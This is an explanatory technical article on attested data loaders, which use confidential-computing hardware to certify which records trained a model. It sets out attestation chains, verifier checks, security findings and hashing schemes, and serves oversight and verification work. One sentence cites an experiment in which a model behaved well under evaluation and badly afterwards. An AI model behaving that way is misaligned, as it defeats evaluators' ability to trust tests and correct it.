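# Attested data loaders: using confidential-computing hardware to certify which data trained an AI model

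## What an attested data loader is meant to prove

An attested data loader is software that keeps a record of the data an AI model reads during training. It runs inside protected hardware, which signs the record. It is meant to let an outside party check a developer's claim about training data without receiving the data. It combines research on verifiable records of training runs with confidential computing, a family of processor features that chip makers sell mainly to protect customers' data in the cloud.

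### How a training run consumes data

A developer begins with a corpus, a large collection of text, images or other material, and divides it into records. A record may be a web page, a source-code file or a passage of fixed length. The data loader is the part of the training program that fetches records from storage, puts them in order (usually a shuffled one) and groups them into batches. Each batch feeds one update of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, the update at step t is

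Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(Wₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here Bₜ is the batch, L is the model's average error on it, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. One pass through the whole corpus is an epoch. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the last checkpoint is the finished model.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a small run in which they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on batches of 491,520 tokens (words or fragments of words). The run lasted 18,000 steps and covered about 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every thousand steps. The final file of weights contains no list of those tokens. Each batch changed the weights slightly, and thousands of later batches changed them further. In an ordinary training program,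 the data loader is the last point where the records are still separate and identifiable.

### Hashes, protected hardware and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated hash. If the function is sound, there is no practical way to find two inputs that share a hash, or to recover an input that one could not have guessed. A developer who publishes the hash of a file therefore commits to that file without disclosing it, and anyone who later receives the file can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

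A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the processor encrypts the memory inside the TEE and keeps a measurement, which is a hash of the code and data loaded there. The chip maker NVIDIA presents the technology as a way to keep models and data out of reach of whoever runs the servers. When a TEE is used to check training data, however, the developer may own the server, write the training code and have a motive to deceive, so the TEE has to protect the record of which data was used from the machine's operator.

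Attestation makes a TEE useful to someone at a distance. In an example from the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, the speaker asks a colleague they do not trust to run a program inside a TEE, and the colleague says he has done so. The speaker cannot rely on that answer, because it comes from the person under suspicion. With attestation, the processor signs a statement of its measurements with a secret attestation key. The vendor supplies a certificate for that key, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes, so an outsider can trace the signature to a genuine chip. The outsider then compares the reported measurement with a reference value, the hash of a program that someone they trust has already examined. Anyone who steals the attestation key can forge the signed statement.

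Researchers call the developer the prover and the outsider the verifier. The verifier might be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign state. Choi and colleagues treat a dishonest prover as a "covert adversary", who will lie about the data only if the lie is likely to go unnoticed.

### The claim

In full, the claim that the prover wants the verifier to accept is this:

> This measured program, on this genuine hardware, read records with these hashes and produced weights with this hash.

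The program's measurement must match the reference value, and the vendor's certificate must cover the key that signed the statement. The hashes of the records make up the data record, the signed summary of everything the loader read. The hash of the weights lets the verifier confirm that the model being sold or examined came out of this run. All of this must be bound into one statement, called a workload certificate in the wider literature, or a prover could pair an acceptable data record with a different model.

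Hashes establish which data the program read, but not whether that data is acceptable. A verifier with a copy of a banned document can hash it and look for a match. But a person or another attested program must inspect the data itself to determine whether an unfamiliar corpus contains instructions for writing malware.

Testing the finished model would be simpler, but a test only shows how the model behaves on the inputs the tester thought to try. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that a developer can train a model on the test questions, and they cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model behaved well under evaluation and badly afterwards. Retraining the model from its declared code and data does not establish which data trained it either, because the same code and data can give different weights on each run. An auditor who knows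 the training data can choose better tests. Choi and colleagues give the example of texts on writing cyber exploits, whose presence in the corpus would suggest what to test.

Some rules would also concern the data directly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a treaty might require training runs to use specific types of data. No one could confirm compliance with much confidence by examining the model's answers.

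### Earlier schemes: keep a log, re-run part of it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the first of these schemes, *Proof-of-Learning*, so that a developer in an ownership dispute could show that it had trained the model. They also wanted firms to be able to check training that they outsource to other people's computers. The prover logs a checkpoint every k steps, the indices of the records in each batch, a hash of each batch, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps on the logged batches and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint. Chips introduce small random differences, so the verifier accepts any distance below a tolerance δ. To save computation, the verifier re-runs only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each epoch, where a forger's shortcuts should be easiest to see.

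Proof-of-learning already includes hashes of the training batches, but the prover computes them on a machine that nobody else controls, so they are evidence only once the verifier re-runs the steps. The scheme also guards only against cheats who use less computing power than honest training would take. That is enough in a dispute with a thief, who gains nothing by using more, but a government hiding a forbidden dataset might willingly use twice as much. The tolerance for differences between checkpoints is another weakness. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that a distance reduces a huge number of weights to a single figure, so several different checkpoints can pass. Other researchers soon published working forgeries, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both the robustness of proof-of-learning and its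 overhead at large scale as unsolved.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to regulation and arms control. In his proposal, firmware on each AI chip interrupts the chip at random moments and hashes the portion of the weights in its memory. The prover records the run's data, settings and checkpoints in a training transcript, and must produce a transcript that accounts for every logged hash. Inspectors check a random sample of chips for tampering with the logging. Shavit calculated that if an owner of 100,000 chips did a run of about 10²⁵ operations, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a chip from that run within 30 days. The hardware in this design certifies snapshots of the weights, but the prover still supplies the account of the data.

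Choi and colleagues then asked how a verifier could test such an account. They define Proof-of-Training-Data as a protocol that convinces a verifier which dataset produced a set of weights, even when the prover can afford more computation than the original run. Re-running everything would be the obvious test, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits put together. Their cheaper procedure starts before training. The prover hashes every record, joins the hashes end to end with a random number r, and hashes the result to obtain a seed:

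s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one record produces a completely different order, so a prover cannot train first and then construct a harmless dataset to match the checkpoints.

After training, the prover hands over the transcript and the verifier looks for traces of each stretch of data in the checkpoints. The test relies on a quirk of training, which is that models briefly fit their most recent data too well. For a record d and weights W, the authors measure

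M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out records) − (loss on d)

where loss is the model's error. In honest runs M peaked, on average, at the checkpoint directly after the segment containing d. When the authors invented checkpoints by interpolating between real ones, the pattern disappeared. Using 1% of the records in each segment, the new tests cost about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

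Undeclared data is harder to catch, because a verifier cannot test whether the model has memorized records they don't know about. Instead, the verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, retrains on the declared records, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. When the authors added 5% extra data from the code-hosting site GitHub to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far and retraining exposed the difference. They acknowledge that a modest addition confined to a few segments would go undetected, and that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. Retraining only a sample of segments can also miss an altered one. If a run has 18 segments and a verifier retrains two at random, the chance of hitting a single altered segment is one in nine.

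Retraining also requires the verifier to have the records themselves, not just their hashes, along with the weights, the code and similar chips. Developers guard most of these closely. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, which Choi and colleagues also mention. This is a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to any outside network. The prover first hands over hashes of the transcript. Later the prover loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports only the outcome. Shavit expects that keeping the cluster compatible with the provers' own hardware could be quite difficult. Before using one, two rival states would also have to agree on a computer that neither could have rigged.

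### What signing at the time of reading changes

Akkus and Rimac (2026) observe that some properties of a computation, such as its location or energy use, exist only while it is running, so a system must capture them then or lose them. Which records a program read is arguably another such property, because the disks look the same afterwards whether the program read every file or half of them.

An attested data loader hashes each record as it arrives, so the verifier checks a signature and some hashes instead of reconstructing the training history. The verifier can do this without the data, matching chips or a trusted cluster. Checks based on sampling can miss small additions, but here even one extra record changes the hashes, provided that it comes in through the loader. The approach might also work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from data that it generates during the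 run. The seed method fails there because the prover cannot hash data in advance if the model has not generated it yet.

In exchange, the verifier has to trust the hardware. Shavit warned in 2023 that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, so his scheme includes inspectors.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a software design that signs an entry for every training update, covering the batch and compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after, and replays a random selection of steps. It slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 on a model with 2 billion weights. The signing code runs in a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma state as an engineering assumption that the trainer cannot forge or extract it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on a chip maker's key instead of scrambled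 code. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret, would need no such key. Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on such proofs for training as only beginning.

### Present use

No law, international agreement or AI laboratory is known to rely on hardware-attested records of training data. This is only weak evidence that none does, since a company could use such a system internally without announcing it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rules for the most advanced models are often based on the amount of computation used in training, and that enforcing them depends on developers' own reports. Aguirre and Millet make the same complaint about the documentation that the EU's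 AI Act requires.

AICert, which Aguirre and Millet presented in July 2024 as a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and the startup Mithril Security, is the nearest thing to a pilot. It covers fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) but not training from scratch. At its release it worked only with publicly available data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes AICert as still under development in August 2025 and advises against using it in production. Research prototypes such as *PAL*M* (2026) are more technically advanced.

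Cloud companies have many of the parts needed for an attested data loader. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested that customers might use TEEs to prove that they did, or did not, train on a particular dataset, but added that nobody had yet fully validated the techniques in production. Two papers from September 2026 suggest that this gap remains. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that most widely available TEEs are still on the CPU, where training a large model is often impractical. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds only partial support even for inference, which means running a finished model. It reports that Google rents out confidential virtual machines and offers an attestation service, but that neither Google's Vertex AI inference service nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers call a model inside a TEE.

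## How the processor and the GPU certify the software they run

A data loader runs on a server's CPU, while nearly all the arithmetic of training takes place on GPUs, so the verifier needs attestations from both. The loader runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. NVIDIA's GPUs from the H100 on have a confidential mode, in which the GPU accepts work only over an encrypted link from a CVM and can sign a report on its own state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that this mode requires a CPU with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

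### An attestation on Intel TDX

Intel calls a CVM a trust domain. The machine's operator, who may be the prover, controls the hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines. Intel therefore places its own signed software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the trust domain. An Intel white paper on TDX lists what a trust domain has to trust: the CPU, the TDX module, some other Intel-authenticated code and a signing program called the quoting enclave. The list does not include the host's operating system, BIOS or administrators.

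The hypervisor builds a trust domain by copying in pages of memory one at a time. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the TDX module hashes the address of each 4,096-byte page, then hashes its contents in 16 blocks of 256 bytes, each with its own address. It combines all the hashes in a register called MRTD (Measurement of Trust Domain), which locks after the last page. If the hypervisor alters one byte of the image, or loads the right bytes at the wrong address, the MRTD will be different.

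MRTD usually covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the virtual machine. Measurements of the rest go into four runtime registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], which begin at zero. Software in the trust domain can extend a register but cannot overwrite it:

RTMR[i] ← SHA384(RTMR[i] ∘ v)

Here v is the new measurement, ∘ joins the two values end to end, and SHA384 is a standard hash function. Only the same measurements in the same order produce the same final value. The firmware measures its own configuration, then the kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's command line, and the initial RAM disk (a small file system the kernel unpacks at startup). It measures the kernel before starting it, so a tampered kernel cannot erase its own measurement.

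A program in the trust domain can now request a report from the TDX module. It supplies 64 bytes of its choice, called REPORTDATA. These usually include a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just sent. The CPU combines the measurements, the REPORTDATA and the version numbers of its firmware and the TDX module, and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that requires a secret key to compute or check. Because this key never leaves the CPU, other software on the same machine can use the CPU to check the MAC, but a verifier elsewhere cannot.

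The quoting enclave is a small program that runs on the host, outside the trust domain, and is protected by SGX, an older Intel technology. It has the CPU check the MAC to confirm that the report comes from the same machine, then signs the report with its attestation key. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* calls the signed report a quote and notes that any party can verify one and decide for itself what to check.

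The verifier still needs a reason to accept the attestation key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how a second Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, certifies it. The quoting enclave generates the key pair and sends the public key to the provisioning certification enclave, which confirms that the request comes from a genuine quoting enclave and signs the public key with a machine-specific key. When the owner registers the machine, Intel checks that its processors and firmware are in good standing, then issues a certificate for the machine's key. The chain runs from Intel's root certificate to the machine's key, then to the attestation key, and finally to the quote.

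### The AMD counterpart

AMD gives most of these jobs to a separate small processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor. The hypervisor again supplies the initial memory page by page. The Secure Processor keeps a running hash of them, which Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* summarizes as

LD ← H(LD ∘ page ∘ page metadata)

where LD is the launch digest, the equivalent of Intel's MRTD. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* adds that the digest also covers the starting state of the virtual CPUs. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, lists a maliciously altered guest image among the attacks that a hostile host might try, and such an image would produce a different digest.

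The Secure Processor signs reports directly, without a quoting enclave or an intermediate MAC. At launch, it creates private keys for communicating with the CVM. According to enclaive's *VM Launch and Attestation*, the CVM can use the channel these keys protect to request a report at any time, whereas earlier versions of SEV allowed attestation only during launch. As on TDX, the program can include 64 bytes of its own data in the report.

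AMD offers two kinds of attestation key. The chip derives a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) from secrets unique to it. A Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) comes from a seed that AMD reserves for one cloud provider, so the provider can move work between its machines. Both keys also depend on the firmware version, and both have certificates that chain back to AMD's root key. A CVM can specify which key signs its report, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. AWS uses the VCEK on dedicated hosts and the VLEK on shared ones. A verifier who wants to connect a training run to a particular chip, for instance to inspect that chip later, needs a report signed with the VCEK, because a VLEK signature identifies the cloud provider instead.

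SEV-SNP also has no direct equivalent of Intel's runtime registers. Its launch digest typically covers only the virtual firmware, which is not enough to establish which operating system loaded afterwards (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). Measured direct boot partly solves this problem. Before launch, the host hashes the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the command line, and writes the hashes into a table inside the firmware image. The Secure Processor measures this table along with the rest of the firmware. As the machine starts, the firmware hashes each component again and compares the result with the table. If the host writes false hashes, the launch digest changes, and if it supplies a different kernel after writing the correct hashes, the comparison fails.

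The measurements on either system don't cover a data loader stored on an ordinary disk. The prover can instead put the loader in the initial RAM disk, which is measured. Alternatively, a Linux feature called dm-verity can check each disk block against a tree of hashes when the block is read. If the kernel's command line includes the top hash of that tree, the measurement covers the hash too, and nobody can change a file on the disk without detection.

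### The GPU's keys, certificates and report

NVIDIA publishes little about how its confidential mode works. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of its design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the driver and an H100.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the chip. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory begins a secure boot, in which each stage runs only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature. The GPU then derives an attestation key from a secret stored in fuses and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should produce a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

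A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA: NVIDIA's root certificate, then those for the GPU model, the provisioner (the authority that certifies individual chips), the device identity key and the attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two, and NVIDIA's driver, the software that operates the GPU from inside the CVM, supplies the others. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, and with it a false chain, so NVIDIA's verification program substitutes its own copy of the root. The program also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

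The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The verification program uses these version numbers to download two reference integrity manifests, NVIDIA's signed files of expected values. It checks the manifests' certificates, then compares the reported hashes with the expected values and rejects the GPU if any don't match.

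This establishes that the GPU is genuine and runs known firmware, but the CVM must also verify that it is exchanging data with that GPU and not with something in between. The driver and the GPU use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes its core as a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which the two ends send each other values that let both calculate the same secret, while an eavesdropper who sees every message cannot.

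The driver and GPU derive 44 keys from that secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU's control processor and six protect traffic with its security processor. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine has four keys, one for the kernel and one for ordinary programs in each direction. The driver requests the attestation report over the same session, so the report describes the GPU that holds these keys. If the operator reassigns the GPU to another virtual machine, a reset deletes the keys and wipes the GPU's memory.

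### How a batch reaches the GPU

A GPU cannot read a CVM's private memory, so data passes through a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that both the GPU and the host can access. To send a batch, NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts it with a session key and copies the ciphertext into the buffer. One of the GPU's copy engines then fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into protected GPU memory, where the computation takes place. Results return the same way, encrypted with a different key.

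The encryption method, AES-GCM, also produces an authentication tag, which works like the MAC on a TDX report. The GPU recalculates the tag and rejects the data if the result differs from the tag it received. To guard against the host resending an old message, both ends keep a counter and use it in encrypting every message. By the time a copy arrives, the receiver's counter has advanced and the tag no longer matches.

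For an attested data loader, the tag and the counter matter more than the secrecy. The loader hashes each batch inside the CVM, but the batch then passes through memory that the prover can write to. Without authentication, the prover could replace an acceptable batch after the loader had hashed it, and the record would describe data that never reached the GPU. The prover can still discard messages or switch off the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave these denial-of-service attacks outside the design's scope, and they would normally stop a run rather than falsify its record.

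NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, also has hardware to encrypt its connection to the processor, which would let the GPU reach a CVM's memory without a bounce buffer. Both ends of the connection have to support this method. Gu and colleagues, citing the notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, write that both generations still relied on the buffer, and that initial Linux support for encrypting the connection arrived in February 2026. Traffic between GPUs has to be encrypted separately.

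### The verifier's checklist

At the end of this process, the verifier has a signed statement from the CPU, another from the GPU, and two sets of certificates. The table lists each check the verifier has to make and what a dishonest prover could do if the verifier skipped it.

| Check | What the verifier does | What a prover could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Follows each chain to its own copy of the vendor's root certificate | Sign a report with a key of its own making |
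| Signatures | Tests the CPU's and the GPU's statements against their attestation keys | Edit the measurements in a genuine report |
| Freshness | Looks for the nonce it has just sent | Reuse an old report from before it changed the software |
| Connection | Matches the key of the current connection to a hash in the report | Forward the challenge to an honest machine elsewhere |
| Revocation | Looks up every certificate in the vendors' revocation lists | Use an attestation key that is known to have leaked |
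| Security version | Compares firmware versions with the vendors' current ones | Exploit a flaw that the vendor has already repaired |
| CVM image | Compares the launch measurement and boot measurements with reference values | Run a loader that leaves records out of its hash |
| GPU firmware | Compares the GPU's 64 records with NVIDIA's manifests | Use firmware that NVIDIA has withdrawn or a setting that weakens protection |
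| GPU driver | Confirms that the CPU's measurements cover the driver | Load a driver that exposes the session keys or swaps the data |
| Operating mode | Confirms that debugging is off and the GPU is in confidential mode | Read or alter a computation through debugging features |

The signature checks are largely mechanical because public libraries exist for them, but they show only that some program ran on genuine hardware. The comparison with reference values therefore matters most. The examiner the verifier trusts has to build the complete CVM image from source code and publish its measurements. Any kernel or driver update changes these values, so the examiner then has to publish new ones.

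A nonce proves that the hardware produced the report after the verifier asked for it, but not that the report came from the machine the verifier is connected to. A prover could run a dishonest loader on one server, keep an honest one on another, and pass each challenge to the honest server. To prevent this, *Intel TDX Demystified* describes having the program in the trust domain create a key pair for its encrypted connection and put a hash of the public key in REPORTDATA. The dishonest server can still forward the quote, but it cannot complete the connection without the matching private key.

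A system that passes every check is verified only for that moment, and a large training run can last for weeks. In the release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA recommends regular attestations.

### Independent examinations of the link between CPU and GPU

The security company CENSUS tested TDX with an H100 on early-access servers at Google Cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports that Intel's service for checking both attestations together did not work on Google's platform at the time, so the testers linked the two by hand.

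In one procedure, a client sends a nonce to a server program inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM). The program creates a new key pair and a certificate for it, then obtains a TDX quote whose REPORTDATA covers the nonce and a hash of the certificate. The client checks the quote and compares its measurements with known values. It then opens an encrypted connection to the program, accepting only that certificate. Over this connection, the program attests the GPU and returns a signed token, which the client checks against NVIDIA's service and the client's own policy.

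The program in the CVM generates the nonce for the GPU's attestation, so the client never challenges the GPU directly, and the reliability of the evidence about the GPU depends on that program. A verifier who accepted the token without checking the CVM's measurements would be relying on the prover's own software to report accurately.

CENSUS identified a similar dependence on the driver. The GPU's report covers its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session while the GPU still reported genuine firmware. An ordinary cloud customer chooses their own driver and has little reason to sabotage it. The gap is more serious when the software comes from a prover with something to hide, and the verifier then has to make sure that the CPU's measurements include the driver.

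The testers also tried to reproduce the measurements independently. They built their own Ubuntu image, calculated the expected value of the runtime register for the kernel and found the same value in the quote. They also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from its source code and obtained the same hash as Intel's signed version. A Google tool reproduced MRTD, the measurement of the firmware, but Google had not published the firmware's source code. CENSUS also found no official way to rebuild the TDX module and compare its hash. A verifier could confirm which firmware and which module were running but would largely have to rely on what Google and Intel said about what that code did.

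This problem extends beyond Google. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential-computing services of the main cloud companies and concluded that all of them control critical parts of the trusted software, and that some also intervene in attestation. If a prover rents its servers, the verifier has to treat the cloud company as another party that could affect the result.

CENSUS also concluded that Intel could derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation key, and so could sign an altered quote that would pass every certificate check, though it said Intel was unlikely to do so. It found an apparently unintentional bug in Intel's verification service and advised clients to compare the service's response with the original quote.

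Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 with AMD SEV-SNP and identified six paths by which data or commands pass between the CVM and the GPU. On the path for control commands, they found that the driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the queue's bookkeeping unencrypted. The host can read which entries are active and change the pointers to them. They write that an attacker might use this to reorder, repeat or omit commands, which could partially undermine the integrity of the computation. On another path, used to erase GPU memory before reuse, the host can tamper with the signal that an erasure is complete.

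They also tested how fully the GPU shuts out the host. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of the registers that a host would normally use to control the chip. The team read the whole 16-megabyte register window in about 4.2 million reads, and 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do, and the team calls on the company to explain why those 1,042 locations remain accessible.

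Many of Gu and colleagues' other findings concern leaks, such as transfer times that reveal the size of a transfer. These leaks matter to a customer hiding data from a cloud company, but they matter less when the prover operates the machine, because the prover already knows its own data. Reordered or missing commands would be more of a concern, although the researchers do not report using them to alter a training run. They disclosed their findings to NVIDIA.

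The path that carries training data is the least understood. Training programs send their data through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, and much of CUDA is closed source. The team intercepted calls to an encryption library and saw that CUDA obtains the session keys for its transfers, but they could not follow the transfers themselves. They therefore marked the path's secrecy and integrity as unknown, and described their account of its protection as reasoned speculation. A reference value can confirm that the CVM contains NVIDIA's official CUDA software, but no outsider has been able to check fully how that software protects a batch on its way to the GPU.

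### What the launch measurement leaves out

All these measurements cover software, and most describe its state at startup. According to *SinClave* (2023), the quote from an Intel SGX enclave reflects the enclave's state at initialization, and a remote verifier cannot see changes the enclave makes to itself afterwards. MRTD and AMD's launch digest have the same limit, so neither value changes when a loader reads a billion web pages after launch.

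The same loader can therefore train one model on encyclopedia articles and another on malware, and both runs will have identical launch measurements. A prover could put the corpus on a disk whose hash is part of the measured command line, but this would only show that the files were available, not which of them the loader read or how often. Evidence of what was read has to come from the loader's own hashes, and the loader can put a summary of them in the 64 bytes that a program may add to its report.

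## How training data is hashed as it is read

The corpus usually sits on a disk that the prover controls, so the data the loader hashes before training may differ from the data the model later trains on.

### The gap between checking and use

Suppose a loader hashes the whole corpus and gets the value the verifier expects. The prover then replaces the file before training begins. The signed hash is genuine, but it describes data the model was not trained on. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Starting the run immediately after the check does not prevent it, because the host handles every disk request and can return different bytes each time the loader reads the same block.

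Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Aalto University and KTH designed *PAL*M* partly to deal with this problem. Their system runs in a CVM on Intel TDX and uses an NVIDIA H100. They point out that common training software, including Hugging Face's, memory-maps datasets by default. With memory mapping, the operating system makes a file on the disk look like part of the program's memory, but fetches each piece only when the program reads it. This saves a great deal of memory, but it means the loader keeps reading from the disk throughout the run.

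A loader has to copy each record into protected memory, hash that copy and train on the same copy. If it hashed a memory-mapped record and then read it from disk again for training, the prover could swap the record between the two reads. Loaders that follow this rule can organize the hashing in several ways, which differ in what the verifier can conclude and how much overhead they add.

### Holding the whole corpus in protected memory

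If the protected memory is large enough, the loader can read in the entire corpus before training starts. *Laminator* (2024) does this inside an Intel SGX enclave. It replaces Python's standard function for opening files with one that reads a file into memory and hashes it at the same time. The training library PyTorch can then take records from the protected copy in any order, and the host can no longer change them.

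This method produces an ordinary file hash. Anyone with the same file can calculate it with standard tools, so a data supplier or regulator could publish a reference value. Hashing also takes very little computing time. *PAL*M* reports that all the hashing for a training run took 2.27 seconds with a 2.74-gigabyte tokenized corpus loaded into memory.

The limit is memory. The Pile, a public collection of text, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, while the prototype's virtual machine had 128 gigabytes of memory. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, stored at four bytes per token, would need 60 terabytes, the combined memory of about 117 servers like the one that hosted the prototype. A large training cluster has that much in total, but each server could then attest only its own share of the corpus.

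An in-memory hash covers every record the loader reads, but the program could train on only half of them. To rule this out, the verifier has to examine the program's code, which the confidential virtual machine's measurements identify.

### Checking each record against a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree lets the corpus stay on disk while the loader keeps only one hash, called the root, in protected memory. Building the tree involves hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only the root is left. When the loader reads a record, the host also supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that record to the root. The loader recomputes the path and rejects the record if the result doesn't match the stored root. Linux's dm-verity, which can protect the loader's own program files, works the same way.

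The number of hashes on a path grows with the logarithm of the number of records. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens divided into records of 1,024 tokens would have about 14.6 billion records, and its hash tree would have 34 levels. With 32-byte hashes, each record of roughly 4,100 bytes would need about 1,100 bytes of hashes, though a loader could reduce this by keeping the upper levels in memory.

The loader detects a false record before the model trains on it, whereas methods that compare a total at the end detect it only after the prover has used the computing power. The loader can also check every record it uses without reading the whole corpus. But like the hash of a measured disk, the root shows only which records were available, so the loader must separately log which ones it read.

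### Chaining the batches

A hash chain provides such an account. The loader starts with a fixed value C₀ and updates it for every batch:

Cₜ = H(Cₜ₋₁ ∘ H(Bₜ))

Intel's runtime registers use nearly the same formula for software, and their final values also depend on both content and order. Liu and Sharma use this kind of chain in their design for signing training updates. It begins with a root record and a measurement record, and each later entry includes information about the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder entries without breaking the chain.

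Hashing need not slow down the GPU much. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning, which hashes the large arrays of numbers that training produces. It cuts each array into chunks of equal size, hashes them in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of chunk hashes on the CPU. The final hash still depends on the order of the chunks. A loader could hash a large batch in the same way.

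It is hard to know which final value to expect, because training programs usually shuffle their data, and a different order produces a different chain even when the corpus is identical. A verifier with the random seed used for the shuffle and a list of the records' hashes could recompute the chain without the records themselves, but a published hash of the corpus alone would not be enough. For the 14.6 billion records above, the list would take up about 470 gigabytes.

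### The multiset hash

A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but the number of copies does. *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003) introduced hashes for multisets to solve a similar problem, that of letting a secure processor detect tampering with memory chips outside its protection. The processor keeps one running hash of everything it writes and another of everything it reads, and each entry includes the address, the value and a time stamp. After a final read of every address, the two hashes match only if the memory has returned the right values throughout. This takes a small, fixed amount of protected storage, however large the memory is.

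*PAL*M* applies the idea to training data. For a corpus of n records, the multiset hash is

MSH = h(d₁ ∘ 1) × h(d₂ ∘ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∘ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i in the corpus, ∘ again joins two values, h turns the result into a large number, and q is a large prime. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. The loader can compute the product as it reads the corpus. It starts with 1, and each time it reads a record, it multiplies the running product by that record's hash and takes the remainder. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so if the loader reads every record once, the shuffle doesn't change the result.

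Each hash includes the index i because the prover controls the disk and could return the wrong record. Suppose the host returns record 9 when the loader requests record 5, and record 5 when it requests record 9. A product of hashes of the records alone would not change. With the indices included, the loader multiplies in h(d₉ ∘ 5) and h(d₅ ∘ 9), neither of which belongs in the expected product. The index is the position in the corpus that the loader requested, regardless of when in the run it made the request.

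The paper gives a short proof that this works. If the host returned a wrong record for some index and the final product still matched, the collection that the loader read would differ from the original corpus, which contains exactly one record with that index. The prover would then have found a collision, meaning two different collections with the same multiset hash.

Clarke and colleagues prove that finding a collision is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, if h behaves like a random function. That problem is to find the power x for which gˣ leaves the remainder y when divided by a prime, given g, y and the prime. Cryptographers know of no practical way to solve it for a suitable prime with thousands of bits, and *PAL*M* uses a 2,048-bit prime.

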